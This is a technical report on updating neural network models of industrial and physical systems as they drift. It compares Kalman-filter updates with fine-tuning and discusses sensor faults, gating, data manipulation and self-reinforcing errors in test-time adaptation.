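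No single window of recent data suits a plant whose valves leak within hours while its heat exchangers foul over months. Jones, Scott and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Online Training with Sensitivity to Multiscale Temporal Structure* that real data often change on many timescales at once, and they call frequent retraining on only the newest data a heuristic. They propose a Kalman filter that assumes 1/f noise, which has both fast and slow fluctuations.

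A short window also tends to cover only one operating condition. For example, a model y = ax + b might be fine-tuned on data from a plant running at x = 1 after the true b rises by 3. At x = 1 the output depends equally on a and b, so gradient descent raises each by 1.5. This corrects the predictions at x = 1, but those at x = 3 go from 3 units too low to 3 units too high. Researchers call the loss of earlier skills through new training catastrophic forgetting. Mixing older examples into the window reduces it, but after a real change some of those examples are wrong.

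### The French lockdown as an abrupt break

When a system changes suddenly, nearly all the existing data are out of date. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) compares filtering and fine-tuning after such a change. France went into lockdown at midday on 17 March 2020. Electricity demand fell, and its daily pattern on every weekday became similar to a Saturday's.

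Their forecasting model was a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves for influences such as temperature and the time of year, along with terms for demand one day and one week earlier. Unlike a neural network, it is linear in its coefficients, so a Kalman filter can update it without linearisation error. Each half-hour of the day had its own model, so each model received only one new observation a day. They trained all the models on data from 2012 to August 2019.

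The filter kept the curves fixed and adjusted about ten multipliers per model. Obst and colleagues either set the process noise Q to zero or chose the Q that best explained the training data. In two further versions, they also added a large variance once, on the day they took as the start of the lockdown.

Fine-tuning also changed the coefficients inside the curves, using 50 to 100 gradient steps on the data since the start of the lockdown. It restarted from the original coefficients for each new forecast, so a bad round of training could not affect the next. The table gives the average error as a percentage of demand.

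| Method | Needs the lockdown date | September 2019 to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | No | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Filter, Q = 0 | No | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Filter, Q from training data | No | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Filter, Q = 0, variance added once | Yes | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Filter, Q from training data, variance added once | Yes | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
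| Fine-tuning | Yes | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |

Knowing the date mattered far more than the choice between filtering and fine-tuning. With the date, the two methods performed almost equally in the first month, and the filter did slightly better afterwards. Without the date, the better filter removed only about a quarter of the error in the first month, because its Q came from years in which demand changed slowly. The filter with Q at zero barely adapted, but it did as well as any other method once it received the extra variance.

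This weakens a common argument for filters, that nobody has to decide when to adapt. When a change is abrupt, a person still has to make that decision or a detector has to trigger the adaptation. Some abrupt changes, such as a lockdown, have a public date, but others, such as a valve starting to leak, usually happen without notice.

Obst and colleagues also tried to adapt the French model before they had any French lockdown data. Italy had gone into lockdown on 9 March, so they fine-tuned an Italian model on Italian data from 28 February onwards. They scaled the resulting changes in its coefficients by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French model. Over the first two days, the adapted model had a root mean squared error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the unadapted model and 2,674 for the filter with Q from training data and added variance.

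The correction taken from Italian data soon became inaccurate for France, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From mid-April its error was 6.09 percent, about twice that of the unadapted model. Further fine-tuning on French data reduced the error to 1.72 percent, slightly lower than with fine-tuning alone.

An average of twelve forecasts, weighted by recent accuracy, had the lowest error in the first month, at 2.54 percent. One of the twelve treated every day as a Saturday. Its error was 6.09 percent, but removing it raised the error of the average to 3.01 percent. It predicted too little demand, while the others predicted too much.

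All these results come from a single event, and each half-hour model had only 31 observations in the first month. Differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point therefore mean little. The forecasts also used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so every method would have had larger errors in real use.

### The subset extended Kalman filter

The French filter had few numbers to track because the curves stayed fixed. The subset extended Kalman filter (SEKF), which Hammond and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead chooses at each step which weights of a neural network to update. One update works as follows:

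1. The network makes a prediction, which gives the innovation e. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss for every weight.
2. The filter selects the weights whose gradients are largest in absolute value.
3. It takes the columns of the Jacobian H that belong to these weights, and the matching blocks of P and Q. Call them H′, P′ and Q′.
4. It computes S = H′P′H′ᵀ + R and the gain K′ = P′H′ᵀ/S.
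5. It adds K′e to the selected weights and replaces P′ by P′ − K′H′P′ + Q′. The other weights and the rest of P stay as they were.

The filter selects which weights to update by one of two rules. Under the proportional rule, it updates a fixed share of the weights, such as the top 1 or 5 percent. Under the magnitude rule, it updates every weight whose gradient exceeds a limit set from the gradients on validation data during the original training, so it updates more weights when the network predicts badly.

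Hammond and colleagues justify periodic updates with singular perturbation theory, which treats systems with fast and slow parts. Temperatures and flows change within minutes, but fouling takes much longer, so a model that holds fouling constant stays accurate for a while and needs only occasional correction. This supports periodic updates but does not show that updating a few weights is enough. Their evidence for that is the gradients in their smallest network, where a few weights had large gradients and many had almost none.

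The filter adds process noise only to the weights it selects. If it does not select a weight for a month, that weight's variance stays the same, so wind-up cannot occur there. But the unchanged variance also doesn't account for the possibility that the weight's right value has moved during that month.

Step 5 can also make P invalid, because it changes the variances of the selected weights without changing their covariances with the others. In the two-weight network, the first measurement left variances of 0.033 and 0.094 and a covariance of −0.020. If the filter then updates only w1, the variance of w1 keeps shrinking while the covariance stays at −0.020. After eleven such updates at x = 1 without process noise, the covariance is larger in magnitude than the two variances allow. The invalid P affects the update when the filter next selects both weights together. Process noise can delay or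 prevent this, and always updating every weight avoids it.

Updating fewer weights reduces computation less than proportionally. Hammond and colleagues attribute the saving to inverting a smaller matrix, but S, the matrix the filter inverts, has one row per output, whatever the number of weights. The cracker network forecasts 31 variables at each of 60 steps, so S has 1,860 rows when the whole forecast is the output. In the test with the fouling heat exchanger, updating 5 percent of the weights instead of all of them cut the time per observation from 0.74 to 0.57 seconds. Updating only 1 percent saved no more time. The filter still stores P for all 9,247 weights, which takes about 340 megabytes in single precision.

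### Results on four simulated systems

Hammond and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated systems:

- **One variable.** A slowly changing coefficient alters how a single quantity responds to its input. The network has 41 weights.
- **Chemical reactor.** The rate constant of one reverse reaction rises by about 65 percent over 36 hours. The network has 419 weights and forecasts concentrations over the next hour.
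- **Diabetic patient.** Sensitivity to insulin falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over a year. The network has 1,574 weights and forecasts blood glucose and related quantities over the next hour.
- **Catalytic cracker.** This is the refinery unit from the beginning of the report, with a network of 9,247 weights and five scenarios of one day each.

The table compares fine-tuning and filtering when both update all the weights. The errors are mean squared errors on scaled data, except for the first system, where they are mean absolute errors. The times are average seconds per new observation.

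| System | Original training error | No maintenance | Fine-tuning | Filter | Time, fine-tuning | Time, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | 0.0007 | 0.122 | 0.0028 | 0.0009 | 0.033 | 0.0014 |
| Reactor | 0.088 | 0.736 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.188 | 0.220 |
| Diabetic patient | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.012 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Cracker, fouling | 0.229 | 0.779 | 0.176 | 0.168 | 1.32 | 0.74 |
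| Cracker, weaker condenser | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Cracker, valve leak | 0.229 | 1.08 | 0.196 | 0.198 | 1.59 | 0.75 |
| Cracker, higher pressure drop | 0.229 | 58.4 | 0.300 | 0.445 | 3.23 | 0.77 |

The table leaves out the fifth cracker scenario, a faulty flow sensor, because a low error there means the network has learned false readings.

The filter was much more accurate than fine-tuning on the three smaller systems. On the cracker, the two methods were close in three scenarios, and fine-tuning was clearly better after the higher pressure drop. The plant changed drastically in that scenario and then stayed at its new state, so a window soon held only relevant data. Hammond and colleagues also report a skill score that measures improvement over no maintenance, and the two methods tied on it at 0.92. The gap in mean squared error may therefore come from a few very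 bad forecasts.

Restricting the filter to 5 percent of the weights reduced its error from 0.445 to 0.342 after the pressure drop. This fits the earlier examples in which one large innovation pushed weights into a region where the linear approximation fails. A restricted filter changes fewer weights, so fewer can end up there.

For the diabetic patient, restricting updates to 5 percent of the weights raised the error from 0.012 to 0.032, and restricting them to 1 percent raised it to 0.050. The 1 percent subset kept only about a fifth of the improvement over no maintenance, which is poor support for the idea that updating a small subset is enough.

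The reactor results are hard to interpret on this point. The paper lists the same error, 0.012471, and the same confidence intervals for updating all the weights, the top 5 percent and the top 1 percent, and the times differ by less than 1 percent. Runs that changed different weights would be unlikely to agree to five digits, so the selection may not have taken effect. With the magnitude rule, the errors were 0.021 and 0.032.

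Filtering took almost the same time for every observation, whereas the time for fine-tuning depended on how often the error crossed the threshold. Fine-tuning can therefore be slower when it updates fewer weights. On the reactor, its average time rose from 0.188 seconds when it updated all the weights to 1.28 seconds when it updated 1 percent of them, probably because each round reduced the error less and the error crossed the threshold again sooner.

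Hammond and colleagues conclude that the filter was more accurate and faster on the reactor, but full fine-tuning actually took slightly less time. The reactor model works in one-minute steps, so either method is fast enough. Speed would matter more for a system like the off-road vehicle, which updated its model five times a second.

### Strength of the baselines

Part of the filter's lead in accuracy comes from how the comparison was set up. Fine-tuning left errors below its threshold uncorrected, whereas the filter corrected the network after every observation. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary gradient step after every observation. Hammond and colleagues list such a method, online Adam, among those they examined for the smallest system, but they give no result for it. The experiments therefore can't show whether the covariance matrix helped or whether frequent correction was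 enough.

The fine-tuning settings also seem poorly suited to the diabetic patient. The error threshold for starting a round of training was 0.06, slightly below the network's original training error of 0.063, so ordinary errors would often have triggered training even when the network needed no correction. Each round made 50 passes over at most 50 minutes of data, although the process follows meals through the day.

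Fine-tuning performed slightly worse than leaving the network unchanged. The drop in performance was within the margin of error when fine-tuning changed all the weights, and smaller but statistically significant when it changed only the top 1 percent.

Another baseline leaves the network's weights unchanged and corrects its output. *Recursive regulator* describes a method that fits a small linear model to the network's recent errors and uses it to adjust each new prediction. If a sensor reads 3 units too low, this method needs only one correction, whereas a filter over the weights has to find a combination of thousands of weights that has the same effect. Hammond and colleagues note that engineers often model the error this way, but they did not test it.

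All four systems are simulations, and good results in simulation do not always carry over to real plants. Poray, Franczyk and Heller, in *Model-Agnostic Machine Learning Model Updating*, compared ways of updating models that predict layer thickness on semiconductor wafers, using 165,000 measurements for training and 250,000 for the comparison. Methods based on a sliding window of recent data did best. Two meta-learning methods worked well on artificial data, but on the factory data they were no better than leaving the neural network unchanged. The study did not test Kalman filters, but it shows that a simple procedure using recent data can outperform more complex methods in a real plant.

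### Settings that remain

As Hammond and colleagues say, the filter removes the need to choose the data. They also say it removes the need to tune settings such as learning rates, but their own list of settings for the filter includes a learning rate η, the starting variance, the process noise and the selection rule.

The filter's R is 1/η, so it no longer describes the noise in the measurements. R was 10 for the smallest system, about 3,300 for the reactor and 1,000 for the cracker. On data scaled to a variance of 1, the last two values are far larger than any plausible measurement noise.

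Q was 0.1 throughout. For a single number with a derivative of 1, these values would give steady gains of 0.095, 0.0055 and 0.010, so the speed of adaptation differed by up to a factor of 17 between systems. For the smallest system, the paper reports each method at its best learning rate. An engineer installing the filter in a running plant would have to choose that rate before knowing how the plant will drift.

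### Errors below the original training error

On the reactor, the filter's error was about a seventh of the network's error on its own training data. A method that only corrected for drift should bring the error back to roughly its original level, so the filter must have done something else as well.

A likely explanation is that during maintenance the weights only have to suit the present operating condition, whereas the original training needed one set of weights to suit them all. The filter can therefore specialise the network to the current feed rate or meal and adjust it again when conditions change.

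The diabetic patient is the clearest case. The network's error on test data was 0.067 before the patient's insulin sensitivity changed and 0.060 during the change, so the drift did no measurable harm. The filter still cut the error to 0.012, and nearly all of that gain must come from something other than correcting for drift. The loss of accuracy with small subsets may therefore simply reflect less local fitting.

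Better short-term forecasts are valuable however they are achieved, but Hammond and colleagues scored each network only on current data and state that they were not concerned with its performance on past data. A network that has specialised in the present feed rate may forecast badly when the rate changes. A controller that uses the network to compare possible valve settings would also need forecasts for conditions that the recent data do not contain. One could test the network's forecasts by stopping the updates and running it on the drifted plant under other operating conditions.

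Overlapping forecasts could also lower the errors. If a test corrects the weights with one 60-step forecast and then scores a forecast that starts one step later, the filter has already used 59 of the 60 measurements in the scored forecast. In a running plant, those measurements would not exist yet. Fine-tuning would benefit less, because it changes the weights only after an alarm. To prevent this, the test would have to use weights computed only from data measured before the scored forecast begins.

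### Adapting a network to a similar system

A later study, *Using the Subset Extended Kalman Filter to Adapt Pre-Trained Neural Network Models* (Hammond, Korgel and colleagues, 2026), used the same filter for a related task, adapting a trained network to a second system of the same kind. It compared the filter with two gradient-based optimisers, Adam and L-BFGS (which also estimates the curvature of the loss). Each of the three methods started from either the trained weights or random ones. The study has stronger baselines than the earlier one, but it uses fixed data sets rather than a stream.

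One experiment used a simulated weight on a damped spring. The original network had trained on 100,000 examples. Each of the eight target systems differed slightly from the original in one property, such as having 10 percent less damping, and the optimisers received between 10 and 1,000 examples of each system. With 10 examples, training from random weights gave 6.6 times the error of fine-tuning, but with 1,000 the errors were equal.

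The paper's main claim is that adaptation succeeds with as little as 1 percent of the original training data. For the spring, 1 percent is 1,000 examples, and at that size the trained weights no longer gave any advantage. They helped only with smaller data sets.

The other experiment replaced the simulation with real hardware, a small kit with two heaters and two temperature sensors. The network was trained on a year of simulated data and then given between half an hour and 24 hours of real data. The trained weights helped less than they had in simulation. One statistical test showed no clear effect on the error, and another showed a marginal one.

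The choice of optimiser did not significantly affect the gap between training error and error on new data in either experiment. Starting from the trained weights did narrow the gap, whichever optimiser was then used. The paper's conclusion reports that the optimiser had no significant effect, but its introduction says that the filter reduced overfitting compared with gradient-based training.

The choice of optimiser made no significant difference to accuracy for the spring but did for the heaters. The paper reports an advantage for the filter on the heaters and suggests that its explicit treatment of noise helps with real sensors. That is plausible, but there were only five repetitions, all on one device.

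The filter also took about 8.5 times as long as Adam on the spring. This is consistent with the earlier timings, because on a fixed data set every method makes repeated passes, and each filter step takes more computation than a gradient step.

Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning with standard gradient methods when the data set is fixed. In their view, the filter's remaining advantage is that it can update a network while the plant runs, without collecting batches of data and redeploying the model after each round. Taking a gradient step after every observation would also allow this, but neither study reports how the filter compares with that method.

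## Telling real drift from faulty or manipulated data

In one of the five cracker scenarios, only the sensor on the heavy naphtha flow drifted. The plant did not change, so the right response was to leave the network alone. Without maintenance, the mean squared error was 0.200. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced it to 0.169, and SEKF reduced it to 0.165.

These scores are computed as if the false readings, which the updated network learned to predict, were correct. Hammond and colleagues do not report the error against the true flow, where the harm would appear.

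Most of the improvement probably came from the filter fitting the network to the day's operating conditions rather than to the faulty sensor. The filter reached similar errors with the weaker condenser (0.165) and the fouling exchanger (0.168). The faulty sensor affects one of 31 outputs and hardly raised the error, since 0.200 is close to the 0.197 that the network scored on normal data held back from training. The network also starts each forecast from the current reading, so its forecasts partly follow a slow sensor drift even with fixed weights. The scenario shows that a falling error can hide a fault, but it doesn't measure the damage.

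Hammond and colleagues call the situation potentially pathological. They recommend combining updates with fault detection and data validation, so that the model tracks the true system. They also suggest that the loss gradients could help locate a fault, but leave this to future work.

Some definitions of drift include sensor faults. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists sensor degradation among the causes of concept drift, alongside equipment ageing and new process settings. This definition suits a model that predicts the next meter reading, but a network that predicts the actual flow should adapt to equipment ageing without adapting to errors from a degrading meter.

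### Why innovations alone are not enough

The difficulty follows from a short argument:

1. A change in the plant and a fault in a sensor can produce exactly the same readings.
2. The filter computes its update from the readings, the inputs, and the stored weights and covariance, all of which are then the same in both cases.
3. It therefore makes the same update in both cases.
4. The right updates differ, because the weights should follow a change in the plant and ignore a fault in a sensor.

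No choice of process noise Q or measurement noise R can make the filter respond correctly to both real drift and faulty or manipulated data. Fine-tuning has the same problem because it trains on the same readings.

Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves the first premise for a single sensor. Each reading is the sum of the true value, the sensor's bias and random noise, so a shift in the true value and an equal shift in the bias produce the same distribution of readings. No test on those readings alone can tell the two causes apart better than chance. The same holds for a gradual rise, as long as the process could change that fast.

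Prior knowledge can reduce the expected error but not remove it. Suppose the readings rise by 3 units, and 80 percent of such rises come from changes in the plant and the rest from sensor faults. The estimate of the plant's change with the smallest expected squared error is then 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. This is 0.6 too low if the plant changed and 2.4 too high if the sensor failed.

The first premise is less often true in a plant with many sensors. A fouling heat exchanger changes several temperatures and flows, whereas a faulty flow meter changes only its own reading. The cracker's 31 outputs therefore contain some information about whether the plant or a sensor has changed. SEKF doesn't use this information. Its model has no term for a sensor fault, so it treats every lasting error as an error in the weights.

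An engineer could add a bias for each sensor to the filter's state. But if the network's output layer has a constant term, the filter cannot use the readings to separate that term from the sensor bias, because the predicted reading has a derivative of 1 with respect to both. If the engineer gives the constant term nine times the bias's starting variance and process noise, the constant term receives 90 percent of their joint correction, whatever the actual cause.

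### Second sensors and balances

With a second meter on the same pipe, an engineer can tell a change in the plant from meter drift, because the difference between the two readings does not depend on the flow. The difference stays near zero when the plant changes and grows when one meter drifts. Finding out which meter is wrong usually takes a third, and even that can fail if the same deposit or calibration mistake affects several of them.

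Klymenko uses a second sensor that measures how fast a quantity changes. In a tank, adding up the rate readings gives a separate record of the level. If the level meter's bias grows by 0.01 noise standard deviations per step, its reading differs from this record by 10 standard deviations after 1,000 steps. If each rate reading has a random error of 0.05 in the same units, their sum has an error of only about 1.6 after 1,000 steps. This works only if the rate errors average zero, because a constant error of 0.01 in the rate sensor would create the same difference even if the level meter were perfect.

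Klymenko tested the method on simulations of a tank and a heated vessel, with 2,942 artificial events of 13 types. With one sensor, the method detected 207 sensor drifts but correctly attributed only 2 to the instrument. It attributed 176 to the process and 1 to data corruption, and left 28 undecided. With the rate sensor, it attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts correctly. The simulated rate sensor was precise and never failed, so these figures are probably better than a real plant would achieve.

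Mass balances can provide similar information without an extra sensor. Suppose 100 units of feed enter the cracker and 100 units of products leave it. If the heavy naphtha meter reads 3 units too high, the measured products add up to 103. If the plant really makes 3 more units of heavy naphtha, it makes 3 fewer of something else, and the total stays at 100.

Every meter's error affects the imbalance. With one feed meter and five product meters, each with an error standard deviation of 1 unit, the imbalance has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so a single set of readings cannot reliably show a fault of 3 units. Averaging 100 sets reduces the random error to 0.24 but does not remove fixed calibration errors. A leak, or material building up in a vessel, also creates an imbalance.

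An energy balance can help identify the faulty meter. If the heavy naphtha gives up heat in a cooler, the temperatures and the coolant flow provide a separate estimate of the naphtha flow. Hammond and colleagues designed SEKF for systems that obey conservation of mass and energy, but the filter does not check either balance before an update.

### Fault patterns and plant records

Many faults leave patterns that a working plant could not produce. The simulated tank level can change by at most 0.15 noise standard deviations per second, so a lasting jump of 6 within one second must come from the meter or the data path. Klymenko's method also treats six identical readings in a row as a stuck sensor, and a sequence that exactly repeats earlier readings as resent old data. In the simulations, it attributed 99 to 100 percent of such faults correctly. But the drifts in those tests grew by only 0.02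 to 0.08 per second, so the limit on the tank's rate of change did not help identify them.

The simulated faults also matched the patterns that Klymenko's rules test for. When Klymenko added the faults to recordings from eight industrial sensors, the method detected 81 percent of events and correctly attributed 85 percent of those. On a real water-circulation rig, it detected 32 of 33 anomalies but gave 46 false alarms per hour, compared with 11 for a simple threshold rule. If every false alarm stopped online updating for the 40 seconds the method takes to produce a result, the network would miss about half its updates.

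Maintenance records can help distinguish drift from faulty data when sensor readings alone are not enough. ROAM, the system in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), uses a language model to assess shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals, and to estimate whether an error more likely comes from a measurement bias or from a change such as a new load or a new relation between inputs and outputs. For example, a note that someone replaced a flow meter yesterday would be strong evidence that a jump in its readings came from the replacement. ROAM depends on usable records and assumes that the main operating condition does not change often within the period it assesses.

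Even after sensor error is correctly identified, the right remedy depends on its cause. *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?* (2024) separates changes in a gas sensor's surroundings from changes in the sensor itself by comparing its errors under the same distribution of conditions. Instrumental drift calls for a correction that changes over time, whereas recalibrating for unusual surroundings may make the sensor less accurate in normal ones. The method attributes the effects of unmeasured conditions, such as humidity, to the instrument, so it can still report drift in a sensor that is working properly.

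Adaptation can also hide a real fault in the plant. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes this risk for a model that monitors motors. Its method detects a lasting shift in the model's errors, then corrects the predictions by the average error over a later period. A delay is meant to keep readings taken during a fault out of this correction, but a fault that nobody notices in time could still affect it.

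### Gates and robust filters

A gate rejects readings that are too far from the prediction. The filter divides the innovation e by its expected standard deviation, √S, and skips the update if the result exceeds a limit such as 3. In the two-weight network, the false reading of 12 was about 18 standard deviations from the prediction, so a gate would have prevented the jump that later readings could not correct.

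Robust filters reduce the influence of suspicious readings instead of rejecting them. One simple rule multiplies R by 1 + e²/(9R), so R doubles when the innovation e is 3 noise standard deviations. The table shows how much the estimate changes under each rule in the first single-number example, where the prediction was 10 with variance 4, and R was 1.

| Reading | Ordinary filter | Gate at 3 | Weighted filter |
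|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 16 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1,010 | 800 | 0 | 0.04 |

The weighted filter also avoids false confidence. After the reading of 30, its variance falls only from 4 to 3.7, while the ordinary filter's falls to 0.8.

Duran-Martin proves that suitable weighting makes a Kalman filter robust to outliers, which the ordinary filter is not, with a similar amount of computation. In one test, the coefficients of a linear model changed from time to time and the noise included extreme values. A method without weights mistook outliers for changes in the model and divided the record into too many segments. Klymenko prefers to remove outliers before they reach the filter, so that each rejected reading stays visible and someone can investigate it.

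A gate can also reject good data after an abrupt change. Suppose b suddenly rises by 10, with Q = 0.01, R = 1 and a gate at 3. The filter rejects the new readings, but its variance grows by 0.01 at each step, which slowly widens the gate. It would typically reject about 550 correct readings before accepting one. An engineer could shorten this delay by treating a long run of rejections on the same side as a real change, but a sensor that jumps and stays wrong produces the same run.

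### A bias that grows slowly

Neither gates nor weights keep the filter from absorbing a slow sensor drift. With Q = 0.01 and R = 1, the steady gain is 0.095. If a sensor's bias grows by 0.01 noise standard deviations per step, the average innovation settles at about 0.1, which is the growth per step divided by the gain. This is far below a gate at 3, and the weighted filter gives such readings almost full weight. After 1,000 steps, the bias is 10 and the filter has absorbed 9.9 of it.

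Assuming a much noisier sensor helps little, because averaging over many readings reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias. With R = 100, the gain falls to about 0.01 and the filter lags the bias by 1 unit, so it has still absorbed 9 of the 10 units after 1,000 steps. It would also follow real drift much more slowly.

A test on the average innovation can eventually detect the pattern. If the plant otherwise moves as the filter assumes, the average of 1,000 innovations has a standard deviation of about 0.033, so an average of 0.1 is large enough to detect. By then the bias has reached 10. The test also cannot distinguish a sensor fault from a change in the plant, so the engineer still needs a second sensor, a balance or a maintenance record.

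If the engineer suspects a sensor, they can leave its reading out of the innovation and keep updating the network with the other sensors. In the cracker, the heavy naphtha flow is also an input to the forecast, so the forecast would need a substitute for that reading.

### An aircraft that learns its own interference

This problem is harder for the magnetic navigation filter of Hager and colleagues, which corrects the aircraft's position and the network's weights together. For real flights, they combined the network with a physical formula for the aircraft's own magnetic field. The table lists four parts of the filter's state that can explain the same innovation.

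| Part of the state | What it should explain | What it could wrongly absorb |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Drift of the inertial navigation system | Interference from the aircraft |
| Physical formula, 18 coefficients | The field of the rigid airframe | Part of a constant offset |
| Network weights | The remaining nonlinear interference | The map signal or an error in position |
| Constant bias | An offset in the map or sensor | Part of the aircraft's permanent field |

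Hager and colleagues removed the constant term from the network's output layer because it would have had the same derivative as the constant bias, so the filter could not have told the two apart. Similar ambiguities may remain. During one flight, the bias rose steadily while parts of the physical formula seemed to move in the opposite direction, possibly because the filter was shifting one effect between two terms.

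The network was still useful. On an 87-minute recorded flight, the inertial system alone ended 422 metres from the true position. With one of the noisiest magnetometers and no earlier calibration, adding a network with five hidden neurons to the physical formula reduced the root mean squared position error from 107 metres to 51 metres.

Larger networks tended to predict the magnetic readings slightly better, but, as with the faulty refinery sensor, a lower error on the readings did not guarantee a better estimate of the quantity of interest. The position estimates, checked against satellite positions that the filter had not used, did not consistently improve. Hager and colleagues suspect that the extra weights absorb the map signal or the inertial system's drift, and they recommend only two to five hidden neurons.

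They also limit how much the network can change. They set its process noise very low, so its weights move little after the early part of the flight. They also scale the network's output to the few hundred nanoteslas of interference that the physical formula is likely to miss. This discourages large corrections but does not rule them out, because the output layer's weights can still grow.

After the first 10 minutes, a gate rejects readings whose squared innovation exceeds 6 times S, meaning the innovation is larger than about 2.4 standard deviations. If S is right and the errors are normally distributed, this removes about 1.4 percent of good readings. The delay makes sense because an untrained network makes large errors at first, but it leaves the filter without this protection while its weights are most uncertain and a bad reading can change them most.

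The gate rejected occasional spikes in the innovations that the sensor may not have caused. Hager and colleagues suggest that the network's tanh functions had saturated, so it could not learn sharp corrections. If so, the gate was discarding readings that the model could not fit.

On another flight, one magnetometer repeatedly lost its signal during manoeuvres, so Hager and colleagues switched to a different one for the analysis. An aircraft in service would need to detect the fault and switch sensors during the flight. They list fault detection that can distinguish learning from sensor malfunction as future work.

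### Deliberate manipulation

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of data that a model learns from. None of the studies described here measured its effect on a Kalman filter over network weights, but the filter for a single number gives a rough idea of the possible harm. Measuring this harm requires unaltered readings, because the error on the altered ones may stay low, as it did with the faulty refinery sensor.

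A manipulator can deliberately keep each false reading small enough to pass a gate, which an accidental fault does only by chance. The gate limits how fast the resulting error grows, but not how large it can become. With Q = 0.01, R = 1 and a gate at 3, one accepted reading can move the estimate by at most 0.30, so a false shift of 10 takes at least 34 readings.

In a network, the damage can be much larger under conditions that the recent data do not cover. In the earlier example of covariance wind-up, the plant ran at one operating point until the filter became very uncertain about the slope a. At the next input, S was about 12.5, so a gate at 3 would accept an innovation of 10. That single reading would raise a by about 92. Capping the variance narrows the gate and reduces the gain, which helps against both accidental faults and manipulation.

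Limiting the total change since the last trusted version of the model would bound the harm from false data. If b can move by at most 2 units before someone reviews it, false data cannot shift it by 10 without a review. The model would also have to wait for a review before fully adjusting to a real change of 10, so the right limit depends on how fast the plant can plausibly change and how much harm a delay would do.

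Redundant sensors protect less against manipulation than against accidents. Someone who can alter several readings could raise the reported heavy naphtha flow by 3 units and lower another product flow by the same amount, and the mass balance would still hold. Authenticating the data can expose changes made between the sensor and the model, but not deliberate miscalibration of the sensor itself. Laboratory samples or a meter on a separate system are more useful here because the manipulator would have to alter those too.

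## Learning from data that the model itself has influenced

Data can mislead a filter even when every sensor works and nobody has tampered with the readings, because the model may have helped to produce the data. This can happen in three ways:

- The model supplies its own labels. For example, a classifier decides that a blurred photograph shows a cat and then trains on it as a cat.
- The model's predictions steer the system. A network forecasts that a reactor will reach 110 degrees, an operator adds coolant, and the thermometer reads 100. If the coolant is not among the network's inputs, the update lowers the forecast. Next time the operator may add no coolant, and the reactor overheats.
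- The model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. If a plant tests a batch only when the model predicts a defect, nobody learns about the defects it missed.

### A filter that measures its own prediction

In the single-number example, the predicted value of b was 10, with variance 4, and R was 1. Suppose the meter fails and the software fills the gap with the prediction. The innovation is 10 − 10 = 0, so the estimate stays at 10. But the variance update does not depend on the reading's value, so the variance still falls from 4 to 0.8, as if a real measurement had arrived.

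This false confidence reduces the effect of the next real measurement. A reading of 12 should move the estimate to 11.6, but after one filled gap the gain is only 0.44 and the estimate moves to 10.9. After ten filled gaps without process noise, it moves to 10.2.

Process noise limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. With Q = 0.2, the variance before each update settles at 0.56, whether or not the measurements are real. The actual uncertainty grows by 0.2 at every step without real data and reaches 24 after 100 steps. The next real measurement should then have a gain of 0.96, but the filter gives it 0.36. When there is no real measurement, the filter should skip the update and only add Q.

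A classifier also changes its estimate when it converts its own predictions into definite labels and trains on them. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and then trains on the label "cat", the innovation is 0.3, and the probability of "cat" rises whether or not the animal is a cat.

### How confident predictions reinforce errors

Tent, a test-time adaptation method from 2021, trains a classifier to be more confident on unlabelled inputs by minimising the entropy of its predictions, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. It changes only the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers, but these affect every input.

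A small example shows how this can go wrong. A classifier gives one image an 88 percent probability of showing a cat and another 38 percent. The first image shows a cat and the second a dog, so both predictions are right. The classifier's only adjustable weight is a constant added to every image's cat score.

Raising the constant reduces the entropy of the first image, while lowering it reduces the entropy of the second. The first image has the larger gradient (0.21 compared with 0.12), so the constant rises. After five gradient steps with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities are 93 and 53 percent, and the classifier labels the dog a cat. From then on, both gradients raise the constant. The total entropy falls throughout, so monitoring the training loss would not detect the error.

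Many later methods use two copies of the network. The student trains on the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

The usual β is 0.999, so a single bad update hardly changes the teacher. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that the original weights' share of the average is βⁿ after n steps. That is 37 percent after 1,000 steps and 0.7 percent after 5,000. The rest comes from students trained on the teacher's labels. If the teacher gets worse, its labels can get worse too, which degrades the student and then the teacher further.

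The formula shows that the original weights lose their influence, but it does not prove that errors must grow. The evidence that they do grow comes from experiments on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with 15 types of artificial distortion. Sójka and colleagues compared the usual teacher with one whose weights stayed frozen. The consistency loss trains the student to agree with the teacher, and the contrastive loss trains it to give similar features to altered versions of the same image. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent.

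| Loss | Teacher | One pass | Twenty passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Consistency | Moving average | 27.3 | 7.9 |
| Consistency | Frozen | 28.8 | 31.3 |
| Contrastive | Moving average | 35.5 | 22.1 |
| Contrastive | Frozen | 35.4 | 36.9 |

One pass would have shown almost no difference between the teachers. A slower average only delays the problem. In a test of CoTTA, a teacher-student method from 2022, a teacher with β = 0.9999 beat the frozen teacher over 20 repetitions but did much worse over 100.

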